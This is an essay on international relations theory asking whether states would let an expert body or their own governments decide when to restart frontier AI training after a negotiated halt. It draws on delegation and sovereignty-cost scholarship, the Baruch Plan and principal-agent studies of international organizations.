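# Why states keep security decisions away from international technical bodies, and who would decide to restart frontier AI training

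## Delegation, binding law and the decision to restart AI training

States that restrict a dangerous technology by treaty often create an international technical body, staffed by experts rather than government delegates, to inspect sites and weigh evidence. They seldom let that body make the decisions that bind them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Technical Secretariat conducts inspections, but a conference of the member states has the authority to act against violations. Like the UN Security Council, that conference is a political organ, meaning one in which governments vote.

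An international halt to the training of the most advanced AI systems would raise the same issue. If rival states agreed to stop, and some years later an expert body reported that it was safe to resume, the decision could fall to the experts, to the governments voting together, or to each government for itself. Three explanations from international relations theory bear on this choice. The first is that states give up too much sovereignty when they accept outside authority over security. The second is that states will hand over decisions when the terms are right. The third is that governments themselves choose which questions count as security.

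No halt to frontier AI training exists. As of September 2026, the United States and China had only agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. But researchers have drafted proposals for a halt that are detailed enough to show what a restart would involve.

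### What a halt would stop

To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Frontier training is training at the scale of the day's most capable models. Developers measure the computing work, or compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button", treats total training compute as a key determinant of what a large model can do. Proposals for a halt therefore usually set a ceiling on compute.

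*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when the draft appeared. People could keep using existing AI systems, but any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

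AI can still improve under a ceiling on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, so their draft also restricts some research. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) assumes only a compute ceiling and accepts that progress would continue under it.

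Chips would also keep accumulating during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers that stops research to make models more capable but lets laboratories keep using compute to serve customers and do safety research. In Gan's illustrative numbers, installed compute doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause. Under Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a proposal Gan examines, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If the doubling held for all five years, laboratories would end the pause with about a thousand times the compute they had at the start, and whoever approved a restart would be approving research on a much larger scale than the parties had stopped.

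The restart decision is the decision to end or loosen the halt so that frontier training may resume. It need not be a single event. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the compute ceiling once met, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. Finke envisages the ceiling rising gradually in a series of increases. Scher and colleagues do not settle on specific tests but suggest some, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and strong controls on misuse.

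Training can also resume without any joint decision. One government may withdraw from the agreement on its own authority. In Gan's model, a government that catches a rival cheating resumes development when recovering its strategic position is worth the extra cost and risk. An expert body would have little to decide in either case. An agreed restart is harder, because the parties have complied and someone must judge whether the danger has fallen far enough.

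### Delegation and pooling

Letting the expert body make that decision would be delegation. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define this as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body to decide or act. They quote a slightly narrower definition from the political scientist Darren Hawkins and three colleagues, a "conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent" that lets the agent act on the principal's behalf. Here the principals would be the states in the halt, and the agent would be the technical body. "Conditional" means that the states can limit the grant and usually revoke it. Bradley and Kelley leave out the condition because grants differ so much in how easily states can revoke them.

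Their concept also covers eight types of authority, from making law and settling disputes to monitoring, research and advice, and it includes bodies whose output is not binding. A Group of Seven summit involves at most a minimal delegation, because the leaders have not granted the group any authority in advance. A council of member states that can act over one member's objection does involve delegation, even by the states that sit on it.

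Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, differ from them on this last point. They reserve delegation for grants to an independent body and use pooling for joint decisions among the states themselves, most clearly by majority vote. A state that delegates risks the agent pursuing its own agenda, while a state that pools risks being outvoted by other governments. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organizations on both measures as of 2010 and found practically no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, pools a great deal because its member states adopt regulations by simple majority, but its staff mostly provide secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but governments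 keep their national vetoes over final decisions.

The narrower usage is more useful for discussing a halt. In that usage, states delegate when they give a body revocable authority to decide or act on their behalf, and they pool when they decide together. If a council of governments takes expert advice and then votes to restart training, the governments have pooled the decision but have not delegated it to the experts. Even the pooling may be limited. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China, and neither could be outvoted if they had equal votes.

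### Obligation, precision and the notation for hard law

Delegation is also one of three components of legalization as defined in *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation here is the extent to which third parties have authority to apply and interpret the rules, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules. Each can be high while the others are low.

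Two of the five authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, added a shorthand in a companion article. A capital letter stands for a high level, a lower-case letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one, so [O,P,D] is full hard law. Abbott and colleagues rate the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as high on all three components, so its code is [O,P,D].

Security agreements tend to delegate little authority. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water binds its parties and is quite exact about what they may not do, but it delegates almost nothing. Its code is [O,P,-], for high obligation, high precision and low delegation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories expressly declined to make it legally binding and delegated little,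 so its code is [-,p,-]. Abbott and colleagues put the US–Soviet arms control treaties as a group in the same category as the test ban. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, with numerical thresholds and a technical body coordinating verification, would be about [O,P,d]. Whether its delegation counted as high (D) would depend largely on who controlled the restart.

In Abbott and Snidal's usage, soft law is any arrangement that is weaker on at least one of the three components. This makes the 1963 treaty soft law, which sounds odd to many lawyers because they use "hard law" and "soft law" simply to mean binding and non-binding rules, as Shaffer and Pollack (2010) observe in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows the lawyers' usage in its list of international AI instruments, where the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention is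 binding and the rest are soft law. This two-way split is too coarse for the restart question, because a halt could bind every party and still leave the decision to resume entirely to governments.

Legal obligations also have weaknesses. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty that lets a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

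Precision makes an agreement more legalized, but Bradley and Kelley point out that it usually makes the delegation smaller, because an exact mandate leaves the agent less discretion. They contrast this with the Security Council, whose powers are so extensive partly because the phrase that triggers them, a "threat to the peace", is so vague. If a halt provided that the ceiling rises once a model passes a specified test, experts would run the test, but the governments that wrote it would already have made most of the decision. Whoever applied the rule would have much more authority if the ceiling rose once development was "safe".

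### A ladder of powers

Abbott and colleagues rank delegated rule-making and implementation on a scale whose lowest level is a forum for negotiations and whose highest is binding regulations with central enforcement. A shorter scale of five levels is enough for a technical body attached to a halt in AI training.

| Rung | Power of the technical body | The restart decision on this rung |
|---|---|---|
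| 1 | Collect data | The body counts chips and gathers test results, and governments work out for themselves whether training can resume. |
| 2 | Report findings | The body declares whether the conditions for a restart have been met, and governments decide what follows from that. |
| 3 | Recommend | The body advises governments to restart or to wait, and they are free to ignore it. |
| 4 | Decide subject to veto | The body decides to restart, and training resumes unless governments block the decision. |
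| 5 | Decide with binding force | The body alone settles the matter, and no party may lawfully resume until it agrees. |

Existing treaties do distinguish collecting from reporting. Bradley and Kelley note that some monitoring bodies can only gather and pass on information, while others may declare whether a state is complying. The larger gap is between recommending and deciding. Abbott and Snidal give a lower-case d to institutions that monitor, gather substantial information or offer non-binding arbitration, and a capital D to those with strong adjudicative or independent administrative power. On that reading, the first three rungs (collecting, reporting and recommending) rate a lower-case d at most. Sovereignty costs, meaning what a state loses by accepting outside authority, also rise most steeply between recommending and deciding.

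The order of the middle rungs is less certain than it looks in a table. Abbott and colleagues rank monitoring with publicity above recommendations with confidential monitoring. A published finding that the danger has passed might indeed put more pressure on a reluctant government than private advice to restart. A finding can even amount to a decision. Finke considers an agreement in which limits can be relaxed only if an expert council approves. If that approval is enough to raise the ceiling, the council is on rung 5, even if its only formal task is to answer a technical question.

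Rung 4 covers arrangements that differ widely in practice. Each government keeps nearly all the control it had if it can block the restart alone, but not if blocking takes a majority, because a lone objector would then lose. Much also depends on what happens when nobody acts. Hooghe and Marks describe how the International Maritime Organization now routinely presumes that a member has ratified a new rule unless it objects within a set time. The organization made this change because the required number of ratifications had become hard to reach. A similar rule for a halt would let training resume unless governments objected in time. A fixed expiry date would have a similar effect without any expert decision, since the halt would end unless the parties agreed to extend it.

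An expert body on rung 5, the top of the ladder, would have power mainly through its ability to refuse, since a decision to restart would permit training but not require it. Bradley and Kelley describe a close parallel in the Security Council's power to authorize the use of force, which makes otherwise illegal conduct legal. They count this as delegation even by the permanent members, who can veto a resolution but cannot pass one alone. The expert body's refusal would matter most to a government that had already decided to resume training, but that government might not comply. Rulings of the International Court of Justice bind the states in a dispute, yet the court has no direct means of enforcing them, and Finke expects that great powers' main reason to comply with an AI limit would be to protect their reputations.

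A body can also have less freedom than its formal authority suggests. Governments may appoint and dismiss its staff, withhold money, or require frequent reports. Bradley and Kelley warn that, with such oversight, a body that appears to have been given authority in a core area such as security may have minimal discretion.

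## The view that security decisions cost too much sovereignty to give away

Governments have good reason to watch a technical body closely, because a body with real discretion can reach a decision that a member state considers disastrous but has promised in advance to accept. Many scholars of international relations think that states will take this risk with postal services or aircraft standards but almost never with their own security.

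### What a state stands to lose

The usual starting point is Abbott and Snidal's account of sovereignty costs in their companion article on hard and soft law. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway 2008) quotes its central passage, in which the costs range from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through loss of authority over a whole area of policy, to "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty".

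Under a halt, a government would lose the least sovereignty if an expert body kept the compute ceiling in place for another year when the government wanted it raised. It would lose more if it could no longer decide for itself, in any year, how much computing its laboratories and armed forces may use. It would lose the most if foreign officials could enter its data centres and overrule its legislature on what happens there, because most governments see control over territory and citizens as central to sovereignty.

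Hathaway finds this range too wide, since any treaty that changes a state's behaviour would carry a sovereignty cost. A narrower meaning, which Bradley and Kelley also use, counts only a loss of autonomy, where an outsider's decision replaces the state's own. In that sense, a state gives up little sovereignty when it accepts a fixed ceiling on training, however much it dislikes the number, because the state itself agreed to it. It gives up considerably more when it hands over the decision to raise the ceiling.

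Abbott and Snidal also regard delegation as the greatest source of sovereignty costs that states fail to anticipate. A negotiator can work out whom a numerical limit will hurt, but a grant of authority covers decisions that nobody has made yet, on evidence that may not exist for years. Abbott and Snidal draw on Daniel Ellsberg's work on ambiguity, in which people who cannot tell which of two sets of odds applies judge a choice by the worse one. They use the idea to explain why states leave agreements incomplete, but it is relevant to delegation too. A government that cannot tell whether a future panel will be careful or careless has reason to plan for the careless one.

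Abbott and Snidal expect sovereignty costs to be highest in national security and lower in technical matters. The decision to restart frontier AI training is hard to place in either category, because whether a model passes a safety test is a technical question, but the answer could shift the balance of power between rivals.

### Why arms are harder than trade

The expectation about security has roots in an older paper, *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which starts from the absence of any authority above states. Without one, a state that arms to protect itself tends to make its neighbours less safe, and even states content with the status quo struggle to reach goals they share. Jervis uses the prisoner's dilemma to show when this problem eases. In that game, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than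 if both cheat. Cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm, when cheating brings little gain, when a breakdown in cooperation would hurt both sides badly, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

Robert Jervis later gave three reasons why states find it harder to build lasting rules for security than for the economy. Security concerns are often competitive by nature, mistakes are hard to recover from, and a state has trouble judging how much security it has or needs. The third reason would complicate a halt to frontier AI training, because governments would have to estimate how much military advantage a rival could gain from a model that does not exist yet.

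Jervis did find one security arrangement that worked, the Concert of Europe. After the defeat of Napoleon, the great powers held back from easy gains because they expected the others to do the same. But the Concert had no independent staff with authority over its members. Ministers consulted one another and made the decisions themselves, so the best example of cooperation in this literature involved no delegation to experts. Jervis also allowed that the degree of conflict may matter more than the subject, since some security issues divide states less than some economic ones do. The argument therefore applies mainly to rivals with a lot to fear from each other, and much less to other questions that a government labels "security".

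States cooperate extensively in economics without a world government, as Lipson pointed out in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), so the lack of one cannot fully explain their reluctance to cooperate on security either. Lipson attributes the difference to how quickly and how badly a state suffers when its partner defects. A government that faces an illegal tariff can retaliate with its own and will have lost some trade in the meantime. But it may discover a secret weapons programme too late to respond at all.

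Suppose each player earns 3 points a round when both cooperate, 1 when both cheat, and 5 for cheating a partner who cooperates. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to each round compared with the one before. If a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when *w* is at least 1/2, a condition any reasonably patient government would meet.

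Suppose that cheating has a chance *q* of crippling the victim, in which case the cheat collects 5 points in every later round. Honesty is then the better choice only if *w*(1 − *q*) is at least 1/2. In a tariff dispute *q* is close to zero, so the risk makes almost no difference. But once *q* reaches 1/2, no amount of patience will sustain the agreement, because the threat of later retaliation won't deter a state that expects the victim to be unable to carry it out.

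Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, added a concern about who gains more. Realists such as Mearsheimer explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power. In Mearsheimer's version, states have no authority above them, always have some means of hurting one another and can never be certain of one another's intentions. They want above all to survive, and they plan accordingly. Such states often cooperate, but each considers how the gains will be divided as well as how large its own will be, because a rival that gains more today may turn the surplus into military strength. An agreement that would make both sides better off can therefore fail. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still describes great power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialized states.

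### From one wrong decision to an unacceptable risk

Lipson and Mearsheimer wrote about partners who cheat, but their reasoning also applies to an expert panel that makes an honest mistake. The panel might approve a restart when one side has hidden a large stock of chips, or refuse one while a rival is already training in secret. In either case, a state that trusted the panel would be in the same position as one whose partner had cheated.

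Suppose a government gains 1 unit from following the panel when the panel is right and loses 4 when it is wrong. The government should accept the arrangement as long as it expects the panel to be wrong less than one time in five. This calculation roughly fits mistakes over matters such as customs classification, because the government can appeal, retaliate or wait for the next case.

If the mistake is permanent, the government has to count the harm in every later year. If that raises the total from 4 units to 999, the panel must be wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. The government may also fear relative loss. If it gives the rival's gain from the error as much weight as its own loss, the harm doubles and the tolerable error rate falls to about one in two thousand.

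Within a country, a court could limit the harm from a wrong decision by reversing it or awarding damages. No higher authority can do that among states, so the government bears the loss alone. The panel also can't easily show that it is reliable enough, because it might make only a handful of decisions about restarting frontier training in its existence. An agency that certifies thousands of aircraft parts, by contrast, builds up a record that anyone can check. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real government would not reason this neatly, but it is hard to dispute that even a panel the government considers excellent could fall well short of the reliability it would need to hand over the decision.

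Part of the realist case works against this conclusion. Mearsheimer holds that institutions have minimal influence on what states do, because states must choose to obey the rules they make. If that is right, a government gives up little sovereignty by granting a panel formal authority, since it will ignore rulings it dislikes. A state loses much sovereignty only if the panel's decisions bind someone in practice. The sovereignty argument is most convincing when a government with independent courts and a watchful press would comply with a refusal and its rival would not.

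Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, also doubted Mearsheimer's explanation for policymakers' strong faith in institutions. Mearsheimer attributed it to American policymakers' ideological hostility to realism. Keohane and Martin found such a collective delusion hard to reconcile with realist theory's dominant role in policy discussions.

Slenzok raises another objection to realism in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, arguing that the theory treats national survival as an absolute goal and neglects scarcity, which forces states to trade one goal against another. This seems largely right. Governments accept some danger to save money or keep allies, so an "unacceptable" risk is really one that is worse than the alternatives. During a halt, the alternative to trusting a panel might be a race that governments think could kill a large part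 of their populations, so delegating the decision could be worthwhile even if it meant giving up a great deal of sovereignty.

### The Baruch Plan

Negotiations over the atomic bomb tested that possibility. On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the new UN Atomic Energy Commission with an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

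Baruch worked from a report completed in March by a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal. The consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspectors alone could police national atomic industries, because power stations and bombs use much of the same material and equipment. They proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself, starting with the uranium mines, and spread its plants across several countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, everyone would have warning, and other states would have plants within reach.

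Under Baruch's version, an International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and licensed and inspected the rest. Today's nuclear inspectorate has far weaker powers. Baruch also added punishment for violators, and wanted the UN Security Council to have "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. The plan therefore combined delegation with pooling. Experts would have run the industry, and governments would have voted on sanctions, with none able to veto sanctions against itself.

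The United States would have stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its full knowledge of how to make them only after the control system was operating, with penalties in place. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors and inspectors while the American arsenal still existed. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In August, President Truman signed a law that tightly restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries.

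Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had already proposed the opposite sequence on 19 June. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. Gromyko also rejected any weakening of the veto. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in a United Nations where the majority leaned towards Washington. An authority that ran mines and plants on Soviet soil would have been an agent Moscow could not dismiss, and its staff would have learned a great deal about Soviet industry. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their bombs and expertise, while the Soviet Union would have lost years of work on its own bomb.

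At the end of December the commission endorsed the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because no system of control could work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

This episode has every element of the sovereignty argument. The Soviet government faced a transition it could not reverse, a rival that would stay ahead throughout, and a majority it did not trust to enforce the rules fairly. Its later position also fits the argument, because it would let an outside body inspect and advise but not decide. In June 1947 it proposed an international commission that would inspect atomic plants and make recommendations, but it left any sanctions to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

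The Baruch Plan's failure is less decisive evidence for this view than it looks. The plan's terms were lopsided, and Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb before Baruch presented it. This makes it hard to tell whether Moscow objected to handing over such decisions at all or only to doing so while the United States kept its arsenal. American willingness was never really tested either, because the Senate did not have to vote on a treaty that would have put the country's mines and plants under foreign management.

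### Did shared fear lower the price?

Fear probably did make the American government more willing to give up control, at least on paper. It had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made, and it offered to place the whole industry behind that weapon under an international authority. That offer is hard to imagine without the fear Hiroshima had caused. The earlier arithmetic also supports this. If both sides dread a breakdown so much that mutual cheating is worth −3 points instead of 1, honesty is the better choice when *w*(1 − *q*) is at least 1/4. A patient government can then tolerate a nearly 3/4 chance of being crippled, whereas the limit before was 1/2.

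But the same weapon also raises that chance. Under Jervis's conditions for cooperation, the bomb helped by making a breakdown worse for both sides, but it also made cooperation harder because being cheated became far more dangerous. Lipson saw this in the nuclear diplomacy of the early 1980s, when cooperation on strategic weapons became harder as each side's fear of a pre-emptive strike grew, just when both needed it most.

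Robert Jervis also pointed out that both superpowers wanted to avoid all-out war, but either could do so alone by giving way. A state that knows its rival is desperate to avoid war can push harder and wait for the rival to back down, so a shared fear of war can lead to exploitation as well as cooperation.

Frontier AI might differ here. If the danger is that developers lose control of a very capable system, one government cannot remove it by holding back, because a system trained by its rival could do the same damage. That damage would hurt the rival too, so the rival would gain much less by cheating. A government that believed this would have little to gain from restarting too early and more reason to let careful experts decide. However, it would have to be confident that its rival believed it as well. A rival that thought it could control the system would expect to gain a lot by moving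 first, and the reasoning of 1946 would apply again.

### The reply that the costs are overstated

Many international lawyers think this way of counting exaggerates the loss. Hathaway objects mainly that it ignores consent. A state hands over authority by ratifying a treaty it could have refused, and it can usually revoke the grant, so an international body controls it only for as long as it agrees to be controlled. On this account, delegation is another way for a government to use its authority. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, may withdraw, so Hathaway thinks it is wrong to say they have suffered any meaningful loss of sovereignty.

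Delegating decisions also has benefits. It often lets states reach goals they could not reach alone, which can strengthen their authority over the longer term. In a halt to AI training, the main benefit would be influence over rivals. A panel that can stop one government from training can stop the others too, and a government might well accept limits on its own laboratories in exchange for limits on a competitor's. In 1946 a treaty could have given each side a say over the other's atomic industry, which neither could otherwise have gained without a war.

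*The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle, 2008) rejects the belief that states have already delegated important decisions to international institutions across a wide range of policy. That is a good answer to critics who see a world government taking shape, but it does little to weaken the sovereignty argument about security. States may have given away so few important decisions because they think they would lose too much sovereignty by doing so.

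Hathaway lists four conflicts that can remain even when a state consents. Those who consent to a treaty may differ from those who normally make the country's laws. Preferences may change after ratification. The body may stretch its authority beyond the original grant, and a weaker state may have consented only under pressure from a stronger one. The first two would matter for a halt that lasted many years. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate can approve a treaty without a vote in the House of Representatives, and Hathaway notes that governments with a weak hold on power may delegate in order to bind their successors. A president who inherited a halt might feel bound by a panel that neither the president nor the current Congress would have created.

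The reply from consent is weakest when a decision cannot be undone. Withdrawing frees a state from future rulings but does not reverse the effects of past ones. If a panel approved a restart and a rival used it to train a system with decisive military value, the rival would still have that system after the state left the treaty. Leaving would not help either if thieves had copied the weights of a dangerous model. Even where withdrawal could help, it may take too long. The Limited Test Ban Treaty requires three months' notice, which is a long time if a rival is already ahead and moving quickly.

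A wrong refusal is usually easier to repair than a wrong approval. Delay has drawbacks, especially if someone is cheating, but the panel can look at the evidence again, and a government that loses patience can leave and resume training. The sovereignty argument is therefore much stronger against letting experts approve a restart on their own than against letting them withhold approval. A rule that required both expert approval and the agreement of every government would give the experts only the power to withhold approval, and each government could still block a restart it feared.

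When one country leaves the World Trade Organization, the others can go on trading under its rules. But if the United States or China left a halt, the other would have little reason to stay, and training would probably resume on both sides without any finding that it was safe. The easier it is to leave a halt, the less sovereignty a government gives up by joining, but the less its rival can rely on the halt to last.

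## The view that states will delegate when the terms are right

A second group of scholars thinks that states will hand over authority, sometimes even over security, when the terms as a whole are good enough. How easily a state can leave is only one of those terms. These scholars use principal-agent theory, which developed in economics and the study of domestic politics. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applied the theory to international organizations.

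On their account, a government that wants something from other countries can act alone, cooperate with them directly or delegate to an international body. It should delegate when the benefits exceed the expected agency losses. These losses include any harm the agent does by acting against its principals' wishes and the effort of writing a mandate and supervising the work, so there is some loss even when the agent is perfectly loyal.

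Hawkins and colleagues concluded that states delegate for much the same reasons as principals within a country, and control their agents in much the same ways. Lake and McCubbins (2006) agreed in the closing chapter of the same book, *The logic of delegation to international organizations*. But the book's cases come mostly from development banks, trade, health and European courts. The main security institution it covers is the UN Security Council, where governments vote, so the book is weak evidence about whether states will hand security decisions to experts.

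### Expertise, commitment and deadlock

The simplest reason for states to delegate is that the agent knows more. States that need expertise can even give authority to an agent that openly disagrees with them. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes how wealthy donor countries decided in 1993 that a new organization should take over the AIDS programmes of six international agencies. The agencies condemned the idea, yet the donors let them design the new body, which became UNAIDS. The paper's formal model explains this partly by the need to motivate officials, who work hard on a design only if they can influence the result. In the paper's data, international officials helped to design 65 percent of intergovernmental organizations. The organizations that states created on their own tended to be political forums, which need little expertise.

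Few people outside the leading AI companies can judge how dangerous a frontier model is. Governments that wanted good judgements about a restart might therefore have to give experts more freedom than they would like, including experts whose views on AI they don't share.

A second gain is credible commitment. A government may sincerely promise to wait until models pass certain tests, but its rival knows that the government will be tempted to break the promise later. If an outside body makes the decision, the promise is harder to break. Members of the European Union leave the interpretation of EU law to the European Court of Justice because they do not trust one another to enforce it. Such commitment problems are a main theme of *Theories of Delegation*, a survey of formal models. This gain depends on the outside body being hard to control, so a panel that a US president could easily dismiss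 would not reassure China.

Delegation can also break a deadlock among governments that each prefer some decision to none but can't agree on which. Without it, a minority can block action. During the 1973 oil shock, officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of industrialized countries, knew how to manage energy supplies, but a minority of members used the organization's unanimity rule to stop them from releasing any. The majority, led by the United States, bypassed the minority by creating the International Energy Agency. The parties to an AI halt could not do the same, because a halt that left out the United States or China would accomplish little. If either country blocked a restart that would benefit both, only a rule agreed in advance could override the objection.

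### Agency slack and how states control it

Agency slack is action by an agent that its principals do not want. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where it moves policy towards its own preferences. A restart panel would be shirking if it put off difficult tests for years for fear of blame. An example of slippage would be if the panel's members thought that training should never resume and found a new objection each time a model passed.

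They also distinguish discretion, the freedom that principals deliberately grant, from autonomy, the freedom an agent has left after all the principals' controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

States have six main ways to control an international body: they can choose who runs it, write a narrow mandate, monitor its work, cut its budget, override its decisions and take back the authority they gave it. Governments have used several of these against bodies they thought had gone too far or done too little. Successive American administrations blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which they accused of making its own rules. Members of the World Health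 Organization froze its regular budget after a 1993 inspection report found that the organization was doing too little to improve local health systems. Monitoring need not be expensive, since Lake and McCubbins note that non-governmental organizations can supply much of the information states need.

The bluntest way for a state to take back delegated authority is to leave the organization. *Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations* (Epstein and O'Halloran 2007) opens with the example of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. The United States left in 1984 and Britain a year later, after a UNESCO report that both denounced as an attack on press freedom. UNESCO toned down its rhetoric and reorganized itself, and both countries eventually returned. UNESCO could survive for years without them, but an AI halt would probably end once either great power left.

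*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 UN institutions and found two combinations of rules associated with slack. The first was staffing rules that favoured the agent, together with wide access for outside groups. The second was favourable staffing rules, extensive authority and a vague mandate. A panel of secure, long-serving experts with the power to decide when training is "safe" would closely fit the second combination.

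The study measured slack indirectly, by checking whether states had hired evaluators, set up monitoring committees, or cut budgets or staff. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that budgets also fall for unrelated reasons and that states may not yet have punished some slack. The measure would also miss slack that goes unpunished because states cannot agree.

More supervision may not help much either. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack*, challenge the usual assumption that slack falls steadily as control rises, arguing that agents differ in how hard they try to evade control. If they are right, governments would do better to choose the panel's members carefully than to demand more reports from them.

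### Why divided principals lose their grip

Most of these controls need several governments to act together. Suppose one government wants to raise the compute ceiling to twice its present level, another wants eight times, and the panel chooses seven. The second government would oppose any lower figure and the first any higher one, so if an override needs both votes, the decision stands. The same would be true of any figure between two and eight. If both governments had wanted four, they would have overridden the panel's choice of seven.

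Principals can disagree even about whether slack has occurred. In 2011, for example, UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member, with support from Russia and from African and Arab states. The US government saw this as slippage by the secretariat and withheld its contributions. The states that had supported admission got what they wanted and had no reason to punish the secretariat.

Epstein and O'Halloran seem to reach the opposite result. In their model, an organization has less discretion when members with vetoes disagree, because almost any change to the status quo will make one of them worse off. The results differ because disagreement among governments gives a panel more freedom when its decisions stand until governments reverse them, but keeps it from acting when its decisions need their approval. The choice between these two rules could matter more to a restart than anything in the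 mandate about safety.

The veto also determines what joining costs. Epstein and O'Halloran define sovereignty cost as the distance between the policy a state would choose alone and the one it must adopt as a member. By this definition, members with vetoes pay nothing, since they can block any change that makes them worse off. (They may still pay when they give way on one issue in return for a later favour.)

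States can foresee that a panel able to break their deadlocks will also be hard to control, so Hawkins and colleagues expect delegation to become less likely as governments' preferences diverge or when voting rules do not match the distribution of power. In the UNAIDS paper's model, delegation is impossible if states' preferences lie too far apart on either side of those of the officials who would do the work.

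Even a panel that no one can override has to keep its member states from leaving. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that an organization's authority extends only as far as the "biggest weakest link" will tolerate, meaning the least internationally minded member whose exit would end the arrangement. In a halt between the United States and China, that would be whichever country was less attached to the halt at the time. A panel could formally override that government's objections, but only as long as the government still preferred staying to leaving.

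Changing an agent's design later is also difficult. Dijkstra (2015), in *Functionalism, Multiple Principals and the Reform of the NATO Secretariat*, studied how NATO adapted its headquarters after the Cold War. The new security environment created a need for reform, but a larger and more varied membership made reform harder. A halt might face the same problem if AI changed quickly and the participating states could not agree on how the panel should respond.

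### Delegation in European defence

The political scientist Hylke Dijkstra has also tested principal-agent theory on the European Union's security and defence policy, under which member states run joint military and civilian operations abroad. In "Delegation and Agency in International Relations", a chapter of his 2013 book *Policy-Making in EU Security and Defense*, he describes governments deciding case by case whether to delegate, rather than treating security as off limits. Each time they considered giving EU officials a new function, they weighed the savings from easier cooperation against the loss of sovereignty. A reviewer of the book was persuaded that governments had acted deliberately both when they delegated and when they did not.

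The governments delegated a good deal of work to the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. It chairs the meetings of EU foreign ministers, the Political and Security Committee and most of the working groups below them. It also drafts military options and passes instructions to commanders in the field. Dijkstra (2017), in *Non-exclusive delegation to the European External Action Service*, gives practical reasons for delegating. It helps to have one office draft the plan when time is short, and a commander is better off with one source of instructions than with 28 ambassadors who disagree. The service has a substantial staff and budget but very few formal powers. It is mostly on the lower three rungs of the ladder set out earlier.

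Governments have also continued to speak for themselves after appointing a joint representative. For the 1995 Dayton conference on peace in the former Yugoslavia, EU members appointed Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, as their representative and co-chairman. British and French diplomats then privately told Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, that Bildt could not speak for their governments on certain issues.

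These gains were mainly practical. In *Institutional Development in EU Security and Defense*, another chapter of the 2013 book, Dijkstra found that governments saved effort on planning, command and external representation, while credible commitment mattered less than it does in much of European integration. So the European record supports delegating for expertise and convenience, but gives little support for delegating to bind distrustful rivals, which a halt would need most.

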